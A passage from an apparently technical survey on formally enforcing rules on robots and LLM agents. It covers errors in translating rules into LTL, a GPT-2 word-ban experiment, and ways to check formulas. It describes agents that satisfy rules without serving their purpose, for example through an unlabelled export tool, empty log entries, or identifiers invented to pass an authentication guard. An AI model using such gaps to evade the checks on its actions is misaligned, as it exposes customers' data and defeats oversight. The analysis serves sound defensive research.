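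This guarantee, too, requires an exact model of the robot, and neither paper measures what happens without one. For example, Yüksel and Aksaray's robot moves 0.2 metres per step, so a charger 6 metres away is 30 steps away. The program may let the robot keep searching until exactly 30 steps remain. If the wheels slip and each step covers only 0.18 metres, the trip takes 34 steps and the robot arrives too late. The program would detect the delay on the way and switch to the backup controller, but that controller could no longer make up the time. A safety margin would help if the developer knew the size of the error. Both dynamics models are also deterministic and don't let the environment change independently of the robot, so the proof doesn't cover a person blocking the corridor.

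*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh et al., 2026) monitors STL rules while a robot arm works and replans when something goes wrong. The arm completed its task safely 80% of the time across 49 combinations of task and constraint. On real tabletop tasks, its safe success rate was up to 45 percentage points higher than that of a similar system without formal rules. Replanning can correct for some errors in the model, but it cannot undo a violation that has already happened.

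## The gap between the written rule and what was meant

Every guarantee so far concerns the rule as written and the events that a labelling function reports. The author of a rule also has a purpose, and a run can obey the rule perfectly and still defeat it. This can happen in four ways:

- Mistranslation: the formula means something other than the sentence it came from.
- Mislabelling: the labelling function reports the wrong event.
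- Omission: the rule leaves out a case that its author would have wanted to cover.
- Empty compliance: the agent meets the rule without serving its purpose, or by a route that the author would not have accepted.

### How each failure looks in practice

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gives an aerospace example in which GPT-4o formalised a requirement about a system's output in a certain mode. Its formula wrongly required the output immediately on entering the mode. The same mistake would turn Rule B into G(*read* → *log*). The agent performs only one event per step, so a *read* and a *log* never happen together, and an enforcer for this formula would block every *read*. Other mistranslations are too weak, such as F *log*, which requires only one *log* somewhere in the run. The trace *log, auth, read* satisfies it even though the *read* is never logged.

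Suppose a customer gives a wrong email address and the lookup tool returns a similar account but no exact match. A language model that labels tool outputs mislabels this as a successful lookup, *auth*, so the automaton moves to q1 and permits the *read*. Each transition is correct, but the agent opens the record for somebody it has not identified. If the model made this mistake independently in 1% of cases, an impostor who could keep trying would need about 100 attempts on average.

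Some formulas leave nearly all of a rule's detail to the labels. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) used language models to translate Virginia's driving laws into LTLf. One law describes aggressive driving through several behaviours, such as speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The resulting formula was G(¬*aggressive_driving*). A program can enforce this easily, but only after something else has decided which driving is aggressive.

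Rules A and B can be worthless if the labels miss a tool that exposes customer records. Both rules mention *read*, the label for the tool that opens a customer's record. Suppose the agent also has a tool that exports orders for monthly reports, including customers' names and addresses. Nobody thought of this tool when writing the labels, so a call to it counts as *other*. The trace *other, other* satisfies both rules, yet the agent may have seen thousands of records without authenticating anyone or logging anything. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rules, since the export may just be the quickest way to find an order.

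One published rule appears to have such a gap. The retail policy in τ-bench allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, which Kamath and colleagues explain as a gift card in the user's account. Their formula checks whether the payment method is the original one or has "gift_card" in its name. They call this a faithful translation, but it does not check whose gift card it is. Unless the refund tool checks the owner, an agent could obey the formula and send the money to someone else's card.

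An agent can follow a rule without serving its purpose even when the list of tools has no gaps. On the trace *auth, read, log*, the agent may call the log tool with an empty text. Rule B holds, but an auditor learns nothing about who read the record or why. Requiring a reason in every entry helps, but the agent can write "customer service" each time. An agent can also satisfy Rule B by turning every customer away and never reading a record. The rule then holds vacuously, because the condition that triggers it never arises.

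### Translating sentences into formulas

A decoder can guarantee that a formula is grammatical, because temporal logic has a formal grammar that a mask can enforce. It can't guarantee that the formula means what the rule's author intended. A program can prove that two formulas accept the same traces, but it can't check a formula against a sentence this way, because the sentence has no automaton to compare with. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is followed by a grant". The grant may have to come in the same step, in the next step or at any later step, and only the rule's author knows which.

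Researchers therefore compare each translation with a reference formula. Three systems show how far validity and correctness can diverge:

- GraFT, by English, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, first marks the phrases that stand for events and then translates the sentence under a grammar mask. It marks phrases because a chat model asked to rewrite the sentence may change it. In one case, GPT-4o dropped the word "eventually".
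- LTLGuard adds similar sentences and their formulas to the prompt of a small open model, masks its output and sends parsing errors back to it.
- NeuroNL2LTL, by Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, rewards a model in training for formulas that pass logical checks.

| System | Sentences | Valid formulas | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraFT | robot commands (Navi), with Navi in the training data | guaranteed | 99.1% |
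| GraFT | robot commands (Navi), without Navi in the training data | guaranteed | 21.2% |
| LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B | 70 common requirements | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| LTLGuard with Mistral-7B | the same 70 requirements | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B | 36 hard cases | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| NeuroNL2LTL | requirements from 13 technical domains | 86%, after logical checks | 28% |

GraFT's best results come from narrow tests. With 2,000 training examples, its accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.9% on three datasets, CW, GLTL and Navi. But the 2,130 sentences in CW express only 39 different formulas, so a trained model mostly has to recognise which known formula fits. When English and colleagues left a dataset out of training, accuracy on it was 63.2% for CW, 41.1% for GLTL and 21.2% for Navi. Only part of the drop can be due to unfamiliar sentences, because accuracy in these tests was just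 48% to 73% even on the datasets that stayed in training. But accuracy on Navi was about 73% when training included it, so leaving it out had a large effect.

Even a correct formula from such a benchmark may lack labels for its events. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that CW and GLTL do not define their events. The command "Go to the green room and then go to the blue room" comes with a formula but no definition of when a robot counts as being in the green room.

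LTLGuard's tests included sentences with the same form as Rule B. Qwen2.5-14B on its own translated two sentences of this form differently. It correctly translated "every error is eventually logged" as G(*error* → F *logged*), but it turned "every message is eventually delivered" into G F *delivered*. The corresponding mistake for Rule B is G F *log*, which on a finite trace requires only a final *log*. An enforcer would then make the agent end every conversation with a log entry, even if it had read nothing. LTLGuard's best configuration translated all six sentences of this form correctly, but it translated "no message is left undelivered" as G *delivered*, which requires a delivery at every step.

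Some answers marked wrong are defensible. For example, "Whenever a and b do not hold" can mean that both are false or that at least one is. When Andresel and colleagues accepted plausible alternative readings, LTLGuard's score on the hard cases rose from 50.0% to 63.9%. Under the strict scoring, its score reached 75.0% when the stored examples included sentences with the same structure as the test sentences. An example can settle an ambiguity, but only in favour of the reading its author meant. Enforcement requires the intended reading, not just a plausible one.

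The benchmarks contain mistakes too. Saha and colleagues found that 76% of one dataset's test pairs also appeared in its training data. Other datasets had wrong reference formulas, or sentences whose reference formula depended on an unstated reading. On two datasets with the ambiguously timed sentences removed, NEUROSTAR scored 96.4% and 100%. The same language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, scored 93.4% and 97.4% with just a prompt and five examples. Current models can therefore translate short, clear sentences fairly reliably.

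Real rules are longer and less clear. The instructions in one of these datasets average 9 words, while Virginia's driving laws average 273. Saha and colleagues generated four formulas for each text, using both models at two levels of randomness. All four were equivalent for 86.7% of the short instructions but only 25.0% of the laws. Without examples, GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 aerospace requirements in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*.

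Since the driving laws have no reference formulas, Saha and colleagues took each final formula and generated one of the shortest traces that violated it. Two readers, and a third if they disagreed, judged whether that trace broke the law, and found that it did for 89 of 106 laws. A correct formula must pass this test, but passing doesn't show that a formula is correct. G(¬*aggressive_driving*) would pass because driving aggressively breaks the law, and so would a formula that covers only one of a law's several prohibitions.

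*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas. The models succeeded less often as the automaton grew and as temporal operators were nested more deeply, while sentence length had a less consistent effect. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) rates the accuracy of recent models as practically significant, but describes an error that is easy to miss. The formula looked like a correct "if this, then later that" pattern but was true in different situations from the requirement.

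Kamath and colleagues tested model-written rules in use, and AGENT-C scored the same with rules from Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with handwritten ones. The two sets of rules differed, and the generated rules tended to add extra checks, so the equal scores are weak evidence that the sets mean the same thing. The test also used only one small agent on ordinary retail tasks and left out the adversarial ones, so a gap in the rules was unlikely to affect the scores.

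*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee that its formulas have the correct meaning. The user chooses a success rate, and the method achieves it on new commands. At a rate of 95%, about one formula in twenty may still be wrong, and the user does not know which.

### A word ban without violations

An older experiment with GPT-2 shows that a perfectly enforced rule can achieve little if it captures only part of its purpose. To make the model's text less toxic, Ahmed and colleagues enforced a rule that banned a list of profanities and slurs. They had the model continue each of almost 100,000 prompts 25 times. An automatic scorer then rated the results for toxicity, which also includes identity attacks and sexually explicit content.

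They compared the original model with two trained versions. The first was fine-tuned only on GPT-2 outputs with a toxicity score below 0.5. The second added a penalty, the pseudo-semantic loss, for words on the list. Each model ran with and without a ban that set the probability of every listed word to zero. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25, so the risk for a single continuation is lower.

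| Training | All prompts, no ban | All prompts, ban | Toxic prompts, no ban | Toxic prompts, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 27.9% | 67.3% | 57.9% |
| Filtered text | 14.1% | 10.7% | 35.7% | 27.1% |
| Filtered text and penalty | 9.8% | 9.2% | 20.1% | 18.7% |

The ban lowered the original model's share by less than a fifth, because a sentence can be hateful without containing a listed word. Fine-tuning did much better, but its filter used a toxicity score, which is close to what the test measured, while the ban used a word list. The difference between 27.9% and 14.1% is therefore weak evidence about how guarantees compare with penalties.

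A fairer comparison starts from the fine-tuned model and uses the same word list for the ban and the penalty. The ban lowered the toxic share from 14.1% to 10.7%, and the penalty lowered it to 9.8%. The penalty's advantage came from the toxic prompts, while the ban did slightly better on the others, at 6.2% compared with 6.9%. The penalty probably did better overall because, like conditioning, it can also make the sentences leading up to an insult less likely.

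The bottom row also suggests that the penalty did not eliminate the listed words. Adding a ban lowered the share from 9.8% to 9.2%, but it would have changed nothing if the penalised model had already stopped using them. The experiment shows that a penalty can have useful effects beyond its rule, whereas a mask guarantees only that the rule is followed. It does not show that penalties enforce rules better than masks, because the toxicity scores do not measure how often the model broke the rule and the comparison has no model trained with the penalty alone. For Rule A, breaking the rule is nearly the same as causing the harm, so a penalty that left even a few unauthenticated reads could be the worse choice.

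### Does exactness make a wrong rule worse?

A wrong rule can do more damage under exact enforcement than as an instruction in the prompt. A model prompted with a badly worded sentence about logging will often still do something sensible, but an enforcer for G(*read* → *log*) blocks every *read* in every run, even in an unforeseen emergency. The enforcer also consistently allows whatever the rule fails to forbid, so an attacker who has once obtained records through the export tool can expect to do so again.

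Exactness can also create false confidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* warns that a checker with a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan. A 100% conformance rate may be more misleading than a 95% rate, because the 95% rate leaves failures to investigate.

Blocking an action also affects what the agent tries next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that a guard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions by two open models on τ-bench. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, mainly because they kept inventing identifiers to get past the authentication check. No other study has replicated these figures. If an agent searches for alternatives after each block, it is more likely to find a case the rule doesn't cover.

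These are good reasons not to rely on a rule alone, but weaker reasons to enforce it loosely. If the export tool counts as *other*, a training penalty on unauthenticated *read* events misses it just as a mask does, unless the training happens to generalise. Loose enforcement lets the model use its judgement when the rule is wrong, but the model may also misjudge cases where the rule is right, or let a customer talk it out of following the rule. If a rule may be too strict, a developer can keep enforcing it and have the agent pass blocked cases to a person.

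### Checking a rule before enforcing it

People can read a written rule, unlike a tendency spread over a network's weights, but formulas are difficult to read. *Little Tricky Logic* studied researchers and learners in four rounds over two years and found several misconceptions about what LTL formulas mean. NeuroNL2LTL therefore also translates formulas back into ordinary language, using the definitions of the events, so that someone who knows the subject but not the logic can check them.

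A program can also check a new formula against existing rules. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, test whether every trace that satisfies the new formula also satisfies a set of safety rules. If not, the program returns a counterexample and a language model revises the formula. They report no violations of the safety rules in the resulting formulas. But the method takes the safety rules as given, and the one printed for a traffic example uses "if … then" arrows where "and then" seems to be intended. Read literally, that rule requires the car, under certain conditions, to be arriving at its destination at every moment.

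Traces are easier to judge than formulas. Suppose a developer has two candidates for the logging rule, the correct G(*read* → F *log*) and the mistranslation G F *log*. A program can build both automata and search for a trace that only one of them accepts. The shortest such trace is the single event *other*, which the first accepts and the second rejects. The developer then only has to decide whether a question about opening hours should produce a log entry. Comparing Rule B with the "alternate response" pattern gives the trace *read, read, log*, and the developer has to decide whether one log entry may cover two reads.

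NEUROSTAR automates this comparison. It extracts traces that some of its candidate formulas accept and others reject, and has a language model judge which of these traces fit the original sentence. The models that wrote the candidates then revise them until the formulas converge. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that all the candidates may share a mistake, which this method would then miss. The traces also contain only events that the developer has listed, so the method cannot reveal the forgotten export tool.

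Logical checks find other errors. A formula that no trace satisfies is a contradiction, and one that every trace satisfies has no effect. NeuroNL2LTL rejects both kinds, and Saha and colleagues found one formula of the second kind among the 107 driving laws on which their candidates converged. Only 28% of NeuroNL2LTL's formulas were correct, so passing these checks is weak evidence that a formula is right. Even G(*read* → *log*) passes, because any trace without a *read* satisfies it. A developer can expose the mistake by adding the condition F *read*, which requires at least one *read*. If each step has only one event, no trace satisfies both formulas, which shows that the rule can hold only when no *read* occurs.

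Andresel and colleagues applied a similar test to sets of requirements. They combined "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made", and the program correctly reported a conflict. When they changed the second requirement to "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as "no request is ever made". The program then reported a conflict between the mistranslation and the third requirement, which made the translation error visible.

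Recorded runs can reveal problems that no analysis of the formula will find. If a customer-service agent has completed a thousand runs without a single *read*, either it never needed a record or the labelling function is missing something. The database's access history would show which, because it would include the accesses made through the export tool. Someone reading a sample of the log would also notice the empty entries.

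The gap is then simple to fix. The developer labels the export tool as a *read*, or counts a *log* only if it contains a customer number and a reason, and replays old traces to see which decisions change. Every later run follows the revised rule, whereas a revised penalty would require new training with an uncertain result. But some gaps are discovered only when an agent does something the rule should have forbidden, and by then it may already have disclosed a record.
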